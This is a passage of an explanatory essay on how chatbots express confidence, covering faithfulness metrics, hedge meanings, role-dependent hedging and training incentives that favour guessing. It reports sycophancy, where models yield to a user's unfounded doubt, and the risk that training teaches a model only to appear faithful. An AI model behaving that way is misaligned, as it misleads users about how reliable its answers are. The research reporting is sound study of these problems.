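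Listeners adjust to individual speakers in other ways too. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment by Gibson and colleagues in which people heard odd sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". When the speaker had a strong foreign accent, listeners more often supplied a missing "to" and concluded that the daughter received the candle, because they thought the exact words were a less reliable guide to what the speaker meant. In the experiment behind *Shades of confusion* (2021), two people took turns as speaker and listener, and each moved towards the other's way of using words. The person who spoke second moved further, having already seen the partner's choices. Neither experiment involved hedges, but they suggest how a listener could learn what one speaker means by "probably".

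A reader can learn how a chatbot expresses confidence only if "I think" indicates roughly the same confidence in an answer about tax as in one about history, and a different level of confidence from "definitely". Researchers have tested both conditions.

### Comparing the wording with the confidence

Faithfulness is the match between how sure a model's wording sounds and its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a common way to measure it. The researcher splits a response into separate claims, asks the model the same question *k* more times, and counts how many of the new answers contradict each claim:

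conf(A) = 1 − (answers that contradict claim A) / k

This is answer agreement, applied to one claim at a time. Another language model then estimates the claim's decisiveness, dec(A), which is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. The faithfulness of a response with *n* claims is one minus the average gap:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

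Suppose a user asks about a town hall, and the model replies, "It opened in 1931, and I think the architect was Harold Lind." Of ten further answers, four give a different year and one gives a different architect, so the model's confidence is 0.6 in the year and 0.9 in the architect. The judge scores how confident the wording sounds, giving 0.95 to the plain statement and 0.65 to the one with "I think". The gaps between wording and confidence are 0.35 and 0.25, which average 0.30, so the faithfulness is 0.70. A reader who relies on the wording will check the architect, although the model's answers vary more on the year.

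If the model had made the same claims but moved the hedge, writing "I think it opened in 1931, and the architect was Harold Lind," both gaps would have been 0.05 and the faithfulness 0.95.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so neither score changes if the town hall opened in 1928. Yona and colleagues consider this a strength because they suspect that models may never be able to fully separate what they have right from what they have wrong. But a model's confidence already follows from its weights, so developers could in principle train it to choose wording that matches. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They compare this to a doctor who doesn't know everything but whom patients trust because she distinguishes a diagnosis from a hunch.

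A drawback of scoring faithfulness is that a model gets full marks for a claim if it names the same wrong architect every time and does so without hedging. Training could also teach a model only to appear faithful. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without using any information about its own state.

A single level of confidence also doesn't show the reason for the doubt. A model may give conflicting answers because it lacks the fact or because the question is ambiguous, and the two cases call for different wording, such as "I don't recall" or "It depends which town hall you mean".

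### What a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means

A model that was nearly always confident could get a high average score by never hedging. To prevent this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight, so that the few low-confidence answers count as much as the many high-confidence ones. A score of 1 means that wording and confidence match perfectly, and Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. In May 2026 they reported that leading models typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

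That range may flatter the models. Consider one that writes every answer with the same decisiveness, *d*. Averaged evenly over all levels of confidence from 0 to 1, its score is

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

A model that asserts everything flatly has *d* = 1 and scores 0.5. One that adds a mild hedge to every answer, with *d* = 0.8, scores 0.66, and one that puts "perhaps" in front of everything, with *d* = 0.5, scores 0.75. In all three cases, the wording doesn't indicate which answers are shaky. A model can therefore score 0.66 even if its hedging is unrelated to how shaky each answer is, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could come from hedging everything a little more.

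Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, have more text in which to express doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how well the wording of those steps matched the model's confidence. They estimated confidence in each step in three ways: from the model's token probabilities, from its activations, and by having it continue repeatedly from the same point to see whether it wrote something consistent. Scores were generally between 0.64 and 0.78. These are not comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 above, because the researchers averaged only over the range of confidence that each model used. If that range is narrow, a model can score well with wording that never varies.

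The results also depended on the measure of confidence. Over whole reasoning traces, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 when the researchers measured confidence with token probabilities and 0.10 when they used repeated continuations. Anyone testing whether a model's wording follows its confidence first has to decide which measure represents that confidence.

Training a model to reason can make it sound more doubtful without making it less confident. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that other researchers had trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence estimated from the activations rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The faithfulness score dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The retrained model's text contained more hesitation, self-questioning and correction. A person who says "wait,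 is that right?" while checking a sum may also be quite sure of the result, so such hesitation may be a feature of thinking aloud in general, but a reader who takes each "wait" as a sign of doubt will still misjudge the model's confidence.

Decisiveness also did not fall much when questions became too hard. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 answered 63% of a set of mathematics olympiad problems correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On a set of expert questions from many fields, it answered 6% correctly, and its decisiveness was still 0.68.

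### Whether a model has a vocabulary of its own

All these scores depend on how people interpret the words. A model might write "perhaps" next to claims it would repeat nine times out of ten if asked again. Most readers would find that too doubtful, but if the model did it every time, a regular user could learn to adjust for this, as she would with an overcautious colleague.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, the researchers averaged the model's confidence, again measured by answer agreement, over the sentences containing a particular hedge. If a model's claims with "I think" had an average confidence of 0.8 in one set, they took 0.8 as the meaning of "I think" for that model and set. They then checked how far this value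 was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

| Model | Average error, same question set | Average error, other question sets | Spread between hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A reader could learn moderately well what these models' hedges mean within one kind of task, but what they learn often doesn't apply to other kinds. A reader who used the meanings of GPT-5's hedges in one question set to interpret them in another would be off by about a quarter of the whole scale, on average.

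Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B look more dependable, but the last column gives a reason for caution. It shows how much the confidence of hedges varies within a question set, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average. If Gemini's hedges averaged 0.85 in confidence, a spread of 0.08 would put most of them within about 0.07 of that average, so "probably" and "almost certainly" would mean nearly the same thing. A hedge's meaning is easier to predict when all hedges mean much the same. Liu and Cohan found that larger models tended to be more stable in this way but also less discriminating.

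For most of the models, the dependable difference was between hedging and not hedging, and the choice of hedge added little. When the researchers ranked plain statements along with the hedges, the order was similar from one question set to the next, with rank correlations of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. When they removed the plain statements, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected.

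They also told models that the models had good access to their own uncertainty. This kind of prompt can bring a model's wording closer to what human readers expect, but it made the hedges harder to tell apart. The spread for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.29 to 0.13. When Gani and colleagues gave similar instructions to reasoning models, the faithfulness scores barely changed.

For several models, a hedge such as "I think" stood for more confidence on easier question sets, where the model was more accurate. People's reading of a word like "likely" also shifts with how common the event is. It is difficult to say how much more consistent people are than models, because a person who answers the same question ten times remembers the earlier answers. The evidence that individuals use such words consistently therefore comes from other kinds of study. The models in this experiment were told to hedge when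 uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence, and may hedge differently in ordinary conversation.

Another way to learn a speaker's vocabulary is to record how often each phrase accompanies a right answer, which is what the employee does with her colleague. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, did this systematically. They first compiled the values that people give to 115 expressions, using an average of 336 ratings for each. They then prompted models to use such expressions in their answers and fitted a new value to each one, choosing the values that best predicted which answers were right. If every answer contained just one expression, the best value for "very likely" would be roughly the share of "very likely" answers that were right. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

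| Expression | Value from people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The right-hand column reflects how GPT-4o's answers turned out on one set of questions, not how it would interpret these words if asked. Some of the values probably rest on very few answers, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4o is always wrong when it says "likely".

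The values' performance on new answers is more convincing evidence. With the human values, the models' wording separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUC was 0.41. Values fitted to GPT-4o raised this to about 0.6, which is still weak. So a model's hedges carry some information about whether its answer is right, and knowing which model wrote them helps in reading them.

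Duan and colleagues also found that values fitted to one model worked fairly well on others, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on science questions. Some of what a user learns from one chatbot may therefore apply to another. However, the researchers fitted the values to hundreds of questions with known answers, while users usually ask questions whose answers they don't know.

### Reading the words, and changing the language

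Researchers have tested how models interpret hedges as well as how they use them. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) collected the percentages that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assigned to 17 probability words in English and Chinese. They also tested ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, in Chinese only. They compared the results with estimates from people.

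In English, the GPT models matched people on some of the words. In an article for Stuff, Kejriwal writes that the models tended to agree with people about extremes such as "impossible" but diverged sharply on hedges such as "maybe". Their estimates often shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, and often became more rigid when the prompt used "she" instead of "he". Kejriwal suggests that people interpret these words from context and experience, while a model may average over conflicting uses of them in its training text. The models are several generations old, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

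A model's interpretation of a word may differ from its use of that word. When asked, a model could say that "likely" means a 70% chance, but still write "likely" next to claims it would repeat every time it was asked the same question. Interpretation and use are connected in van Tiel and colleagues' account of human speakers, but tests of interpretation alone cannot show whether they are connected in a model.

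Hedges also affect how people see the rest of a message. For *How Humans and LLMs Differ in Processing Uncertainty in Polarized Discourse*, Donkers and Ziegler (2026) had 122 people and several language models rate the same social media posts about universal basic income. The more uncertainty people perceived in the posts, the less polarized the discussion seemed to them. The models distinguished polarized posts from moderate ones, often more sharply than people did. They could also recognize hedges, but their ratings of uncertainty had no such effect on their ratings of polarization.

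Ulmer and colleagues point out that ways of expressing uncertainty vary greatly between languages, that models' knowledge and calibration also vary between them, and that lists of hedges with confidence values barely exist outside English. A user who has learned how often a chatbot is right when it says "probably" in English cannot assume the same rate for the Spanish equivalent. The problem is milder with a bilingual colleague, who might be clumsier in his second language but would know the same facts in both, whereas a model can answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in the other.

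### The same questions in different roles

Ulmer and colleagues tested whether models, like people, hedge more when they address someone of higher status. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but varied the relationship described in the prompt. In different versions, the model played an employee trying to impress the boss, a suspect trying to allay an interrogator's suspicions, or a citizen addressing a monarch.

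When given no role, most of the models expressed uncertainty only in words or only in numbers, or not at all. When given a role in a strict hierarchy, such as citizen and monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers.

This change in wording is not a fault in itself. A person asked to play a nervous courtier would hedge more as well. What matters to the reader is whether the hedges still fall on the wrong answers. To measure this, the researchers used Yule's Y, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares four counts. For example:

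| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With a strengthener | a = 40 | b = 10 |
| With a hedge | c = 10 | d = 40 |

The formula is

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here √(ad) is √1600 = 40 and √(bc) is √100 = 10, so Y = (40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6. If hedged answers were right as often as strengthened ones, Y would be 0.

Yule's Y does not depend on how often a model hedges. If the model in the example had hedged only five answers, one right and four wrong, Y would still be 0.6. Y can therefore be used to compare a role in which the model hedges often with one in which it hedges rarely. But it leaves out every answer with neither a hedge nor a strengthener, and it becomes erratic when the counts are small. If a model strengthens 50 answers, 49 of them right, and hedges only one, which happens to be wrong, Y is 1, a perfect score.

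Ulmer and colleagues found that both Yule's Y and the calibration of the models' stated numbers varied widely between roles. Across all their experiments, including one on school and university subjects, the expected calibration error reached 44%, and Yule's Y ranged from perfect use of hedges and strengtheners to misleading use. Some of the extreme values of Y may come from small counts, but the calibration errors don't have that weakness, and they varied in the same way.

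The same six models also answered 100 questions from each of a range of subject areas. Their wording and calibration again differed greatly between areas, which suggests that the problem is not confined to invented roles. Training data may explain this, since the frequency of particular hedges also varies between kinds of text.

These six models are no longer current, but the roles resemble the instructions that companies usually write to set a language model's manner in their products. Two products can therefore run on the same model and hedge differently, and customers seldom see the instructions behind the difference. By contrast, an employee who hears a colleague turn cautious in front of the director can see that the director is there and allow for it.

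### When the user objects

Confidence can also change during a conversation. Suppose the employee replies to the chatbot's answer, "Are you sure? I thought the break clause had expired." Whether the chatbot should now sound less certain depends on how good her objection is.

Say that an adviser, human or machine, is 80% sure of an answer. If this employee objects to 60% of wrong answers and only 20% of right ones, her objection is evidence. The chance that the answer is right falls to

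(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 57%

If she objects equally often to right and wrong answers, perhaps because she asks "Are you sure?" out of habit, the adviser should remain 80% sure. A colleague who has worked with her knows whether she does this, but a chatbot in a new conversation has little evidence beyond her message.

Citing work by Sicilia and colleagues, Ulmer and colleagues report that a user's uncertainty influences a model's. They treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to be overly agreeable, which they attribute to training that rewards helpfulness. The influence is harmful only when a model gives way more than the user's objection deserves, because the user may then mistake her own doubt, repeated by the chatbot, for independent confirmation.

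People give way under social pressure too. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers went along with the group. In later interviews, some said they had come to doubt their own judgment, while others said they had known the group was wrong but had not wanted to stand out. Participants conformed much less when they wrote their answers privately, and a single person contradicting them had little effect.

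Some of Asch's participants had changed their minds, while others said they agreed with the group without believing it. Researchers can use the measure of faithfulness to look for the same difference in a model, by leaving the user's objection in the conversation and asking the question many times. If the answers vary more than they did before the objection, the model's internal confidence has fallen, and a new hedge is faithful even though pressure produced it. If the model still gives the same answer nearly every time, the objection has changed only how confident the model sounds.

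The user can check more simply by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning her doubts, as long as the product doesn't carry them over from earlier conversations. She couldn't do this with her colleague, who would remember that she had objected.

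## How training shapes when a model hedges

When an employee asks a colleague about a lease and hears "I think so," the hedge depends on how well the colleague remembers the contract, how he usually talks and who is asking. A chatbot can give the same hedge because of its training, regardless of the lease or the employee. It may have learned the phrase from writers who used it out of habit, and it may use it less than it once did because raters gave lower scores to cautious answers to other people's questions.

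### Conventions copied from the training text

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hedges a model learns in pretraining are related to what it knows. They trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the language of China's old histories, Confucian classics and Buddhist scriptures.

The researchers first checked that the model had learned some history, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to a typical token probability of 1 in 30. Over 92 prompts of each kind, perplexity averaged 31 for real events and 75 for invented ones. The average was highest, at 133, for real people doing invented things, such as the poet Su Shi passing his examination and then presenting the art of flying.

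Chen and colleagues then asked the model questions and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These phrases appeared in 8.3% of replies about familiar subjects but only 3.5% of replies about subjects missing from the training text, such as the internet. The researchers attribute this to court etiquette. In the old texts, an official often says "this foolish minister does not know" and then answers in detail. The model reproduces the formula when a question resembles those in its texts, but it has no such pattern to follow for questions about the internet. The researchers call the difference only suggestive because their seven measurements came from successive snapshots of a single training run.

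They also tested older models trained on English and Japanese:

| Training text | Models | Hedging, familiar subjects | Hedging, unfamiliar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 1 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| English web pages | 4 | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
| Japanese Wikipedia and web text | 3 | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

None of the English or Japanese models hedged significantly more on one kind of subject than on the other. The largest English model, GPT-2 XL, had much higher perplexity for invented history than for real history, yet it completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

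Chen and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges. The language, the training text, the questions and the procedure all changed together, the Japanese models answered only five questions of each kind, and a count of set phrases misses other ways of sounding unsure. The perplexity tests also used different prompts from the hedging tests. The results do show that a model can encode some knowledge of history without hedging more when it lacks an answer.

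It is uncertain how far this applies to current chatbots. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and has 1.56 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The pretraining task is still the same, and it doesn't require a model to hedge where its own knowledge is lacking. But people often hedge about obscure subjects, and a larger model could learn that pattern. Since models also tend to know less about those subjects, many of its hedges would then be roughly where they should be. It would still fail to hedge where the writers knew something that it doesn't. For example, a local historian names a town hall's architect without hedging, and a model trained on such pages learns to name architects the same way, even when it has never read who designed the building.

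*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, roughly 20% of questions about birthdays will then concern people whose birthday does not appear at all. For these people, the model has learned that the answer should be a date, but not which one. The paper proves that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its text will give plausible but false answers, called hallucinations, to at least about 20% of the birthday questions.

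Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because they teach the model how often writers lacked an answer, not when the model itself lacks one. The proof covers how models straight out of pretraining handle facts with no pattern to them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the argument, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable in a finished product, since a model can decline to answer.

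Instruction tuning brings further conventions for expressing certainty. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges and strengtheners in 10,000 examples from each of four public instruction-tuning datasets. Strengtheners outnumbered hedges in three, though many expressions were too ambiguous to classify. In other collections of text, they found that "100%" is especially common in newspapers, which often quote people who say they are absolutely certain. Expressions common in these collections also tended to be common in the replies of six commercial models, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The researchers could not check whether the models had trained on these texts.

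### What human raters prefer

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human ratings. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhou and co-authors of how reward models score expressions of certainty. Plain statements scored higher than statements with strengtheners, and statements with hedges received negative scores. The chatbots in the study seldom used strengtheners or hedges, but when they did, they used strengtheners more often. This tendency was weaker in models trained without this stage.

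A simple approximation from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, shows what such scores do to a hedge. After a small training step, the odds of one answer against another change by a factor that depends only on their scores:

new odds = old odds × e^(η × difference in score)

Here η is the step size. Suppose a model gives the same answer with "I think" half the time and without it the other half, and the hedged version scores one point lower. With η = 1, the hedged share falls from 50% to 27% after one step and to 12% after a second. If the reward model deducts the same point from every hedge, the model hedges less both on answers it would always repeat and on answers that change each time.

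People learn from their audiences too, and a consultant whose clients like firm answers may stop saying "probably". But raters' preferences also affect the answers a model gives to other people. The employee may get an unhedged answer about her lease because raters preferred confident-sounding answers on other subjects.

Later findings mostly agree. Ulmer and colleagues report that Leng and co-authors (2025) found a bias towards high-certainty answers both in a reward model and in a chatbot trained on preferences without a reward model. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four families of open models on multiple-choice questions. The gap between the average probability of the chosen option and the model's accuracy was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference training than before. Moon compared released models, so something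 else in that stage could have caused the increase.

The effect of training also depends on how confidence is measured. Tian and co-authors found in 2023 that training on human ratings made token probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence levels that models stated when asked. Companies rarely publish the reward models behind their chatbots, so outsiders can't easily check whether those reward models still penalize hedging.

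### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers also choose training methods and data partly by how well the resulting models do on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests favour bluffing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right then scores higher on average than "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.1 points on average instead of zero.

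A test can change this by charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering beats the zero for "I don't know" when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

and since the two *pt* terms cancel, this reduces to

p > t

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint says 2, apparently a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.) The average scores are then:

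| Chance of being right | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests for language models and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit but may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

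Training can use the same scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a reply that declines to answer typically earns no reward. Students also guess on exams, but Kalai and colleagues note that exams are only a small part of how people learn, and that someone who makes up birthdays in everyday life is soon embarrassed.

The argument better explains why a model doesn't say "I don't know" than why it doesn't say "I think". A program that looks only for the year 1931 gives "I think it was 1931" the same point as "It was 1931". This kind of scoring therefore discourages declining to answer but often doesn't penalize hedged answers, whereas the ratings that Zhou and co-authors studied penalized hedging.

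### How often recent models decline

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to models from four companies. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes one of the models. They scored the same answers with no penalty for errors and with a penalty of one point. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, and whatever is left over is the share of questions the model declined:

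| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second when a point is deducted for each error, because it declined a third of the questions. The researchers ran every model on its default settings and caution that this was not a controlled comparison. Newer models have replaced all four models tested, and many of the questions were obscure, so the error rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

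One simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer twice, judge whether its two answers agree, and decline to answer if they don't. In a test of this method across models, Gemini's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A company that compares models by accuracy would reject this change. One that adds a point for each right answer and deducts a point for each wrong one would adopt it, since Gemini's average score rises from 0.43 to 0.52.

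Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. When they did so, all four models declined more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models may not respond to the stakes at all. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

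To test whether the models simply didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold, and they mostly reacted to being offered a way to decline. A human assistant would know to leave out a figure that is 80% certain if told that only figures above 90% should go in the report.

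This matters outside tests because users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. If a company's instructions give a chatbot a phrase for declining to answer, such as "I can't confirm that," the chatbot may use it more because of the instructions than because of any doubt about the answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Guo and colleagues had a model finish its reasoning, give an answer and state a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is

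q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average by reporting 30%, and loses 0.27 by reporting 90%. Reporting its true chance is the best it can do.

The model's expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while its accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Reporting 36% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model lowered its confidence overall and also gave higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be right.

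This kind of reward treats each answer as right or wrong. If a model would give the right answer in six attempts out of ten, a single attempt doesn't reveal that rate. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) used the spread of the model's own answers as a finer target. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three stages.

In the first stage, the model answers each training question several times. A separate program measures how similar the answers are in meaning, and summarizes the similarities in a set of numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that add up to one. The spread is

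H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

If all the answers mean the same thing, one λ is 1, the rest are 0, and H = 0. If half have one meaning and half have an unrelated meaning, two λs are 0.5, the rest are 0, and H is about 0.69.

The second stage turns the spread, H, into a probability that the answer is wrong. The researchers use questions with known answers to fit two numbers, A and B, in the formula σ(A × H + B), where σ is the same function as in a probe. With A = 2 and B = −1, for instance, a question with no spread would have a 27% chance of a wrong answer, and one with an even split a 60% chance.

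In the third stage, the model sees a question and its earlier answer, writes out some reasoning about how unsure it should be, and gives its own probability *u* that the answer is wrong. The reward is

1 − max(0.05, |u − target|)

If the target probability is 0.60, reporting 0.20 earns a reward of 0.60, while reporting anything within 0.05 of the target earns the maximum reward of 0.95. After training, the model gives this probability without answering the question many times.

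Jenane and colleagues trained the model on trivia and tested it on new trivia and on school mathematics, which it had not seen in this training. They compared their reward with one based only on whether the answer was right:

| | Calibration error, trivia | AUC, trivia | Calibration error, mathematics | AUC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.52 | 0.322 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 0.342 | 0.66 | 0.223 | 0.62 |
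| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.157 | 0.83 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Spread-based reward | 0.072 | 0.82 | 0.032 | 0.67 |

The two kinds of training made the model about equally good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the spread-based reward produced better calibration, especially on mathematics, where the right-or-wrong reward left the model about as badly calibrated as before.

These results come from one small model. The spread used as the training target misses consistent errors, as answer agreement does, so the model learns to report low uncertainty about them. The model also gives its probability as a number in a separate step, so the results don't show that it would hedge better in ordinary prose.

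Guo and colleagues came closer to a hedge in running text by training a model to insert a marker of uncertainty while it reasons. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. For a model with a chance *q* of being right, inserting the marker pays when

3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q)

which means when *q* is below about 57%. Had the researchers charged 5 points for an unmarked error instead of 2, the marker would have paid at any chance below 77%. People settle what "I'm not sure" means by talking to one another, whereas here a developer can change what the marker ought to mean by editing one number.

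After this training, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but most of that gain may come from formatting. The scoring required each reply to end with an answer line, which only 59% of the untrained model's replies did, compared with nearly all of the trained model's. Among replies with an answer line, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after.

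A reward can also encourage a model to say "I don't know". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that gives one point for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. Trained this way, a small model, Qwen3-8B, declined to answer 55% of a set of questions about mostly little-known facts, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. If it had attempted nearly all the questions before training, its right answers fell from about 22 to 18 per 100 questions, and its wrong answers fell from about 78 to 27.

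But "I don't know" always earns the full point under this reward, so by the scoring argument the model does best by never answering. Something else in the training has to keep it answering. A smaller reward avoids this problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

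Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained an open model, OLMo 3 7B, to decline to answer according to two stated thresholds. The model did not follow other thresholds consistently, and adding a single line to the prompt made it stop declining. In a later attempt with four thresholds, it answered less as the threshold rose, but still often broke the rule it was trained to follow.

These rewards all depend on whether an answer is right, not on how a reader interprets its wording. Ulmer and colleagues describe a method called LACIE, in which one model answers questions and a second model, the listener, accepts or rejects each answer. The training favours wording that leads the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A model trained this way resembles the cooperative speaker in van Tiel and colleagues' account, who picks the word most likely to give the listener the right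 idea. But the listener in LACIE is a language model, so a hedge that makes it reject an answer may not have the same effect on a person.

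## Fluency, length and speed as signs of knowledge

Many answers contain no hedge, strengthener or percentage, so listeners rely on other clues. If the employee asks her colleague when the lease ends and he says "June" at once, she will probably believe him more readily than if he looks at the ceiling and says "um, June?" The chatbot's "The lease ends in June" has no "um", and it arrives about as fast as any other sentence of that length.

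### Pauses and fillers in human speech

*Forgetfulness as an Interactive Resource* (1987) includes a transcript in which a man called Mike is describing a television programme and can't remember a guest's name. He breaks off mid-word, asks what the guest was called, and then offers "Blake?" with rising pitch. The word itself expresses no doubt, but the others can hear from his intonation that he is guessing.

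Smith and Clark (1993) reported that people answering questions show how well they know something through fillers such as "uh" and through prosody, the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech. *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (Brennan and Williams, 1995) tested whether listeners pick up on these cues. Listeners heard recordings of people responding to general-knowledge questions and rated how well each speaker seemed to know the answer. Rising intonation and a longer delay lowered the ratings when the speaker gave an answer, but a longer delay raised them when the speaker gave none. Someone who says "I don't know" immediately has probably never known, while someone who searches for several seconds first may have the answer on the tip of their tongue.

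Slow speakers might also have sounded hesitant in other ways, so Brennan and Williams tested the effect of delay alone by editing recordings to make responses begin after either one second or five. When the delay was shorter, listeners judged speakers who answered to be more knowledgeable and speakers who didn't answer to be less knowledgeable.

Fillers also seem to signal how long a delay to expect. Clark and Jean Fox Tree searched 3.3 million words of transcribed speech and found an average delay of 2.65 seconds after "uh" and 8.83 seconds after "um", according to Stanford Magazine's *Explaining the, uh, Pauses in Speech* (1999). Nearly nine seconds is surprisingly long for casual conversation, so the difference is easier to believe than the exact values. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that speakers produce "uh" and "um" as they would any other word. If they are right, a filler can be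 a deliberate warning of a delay as well as a symptom of difficulty.

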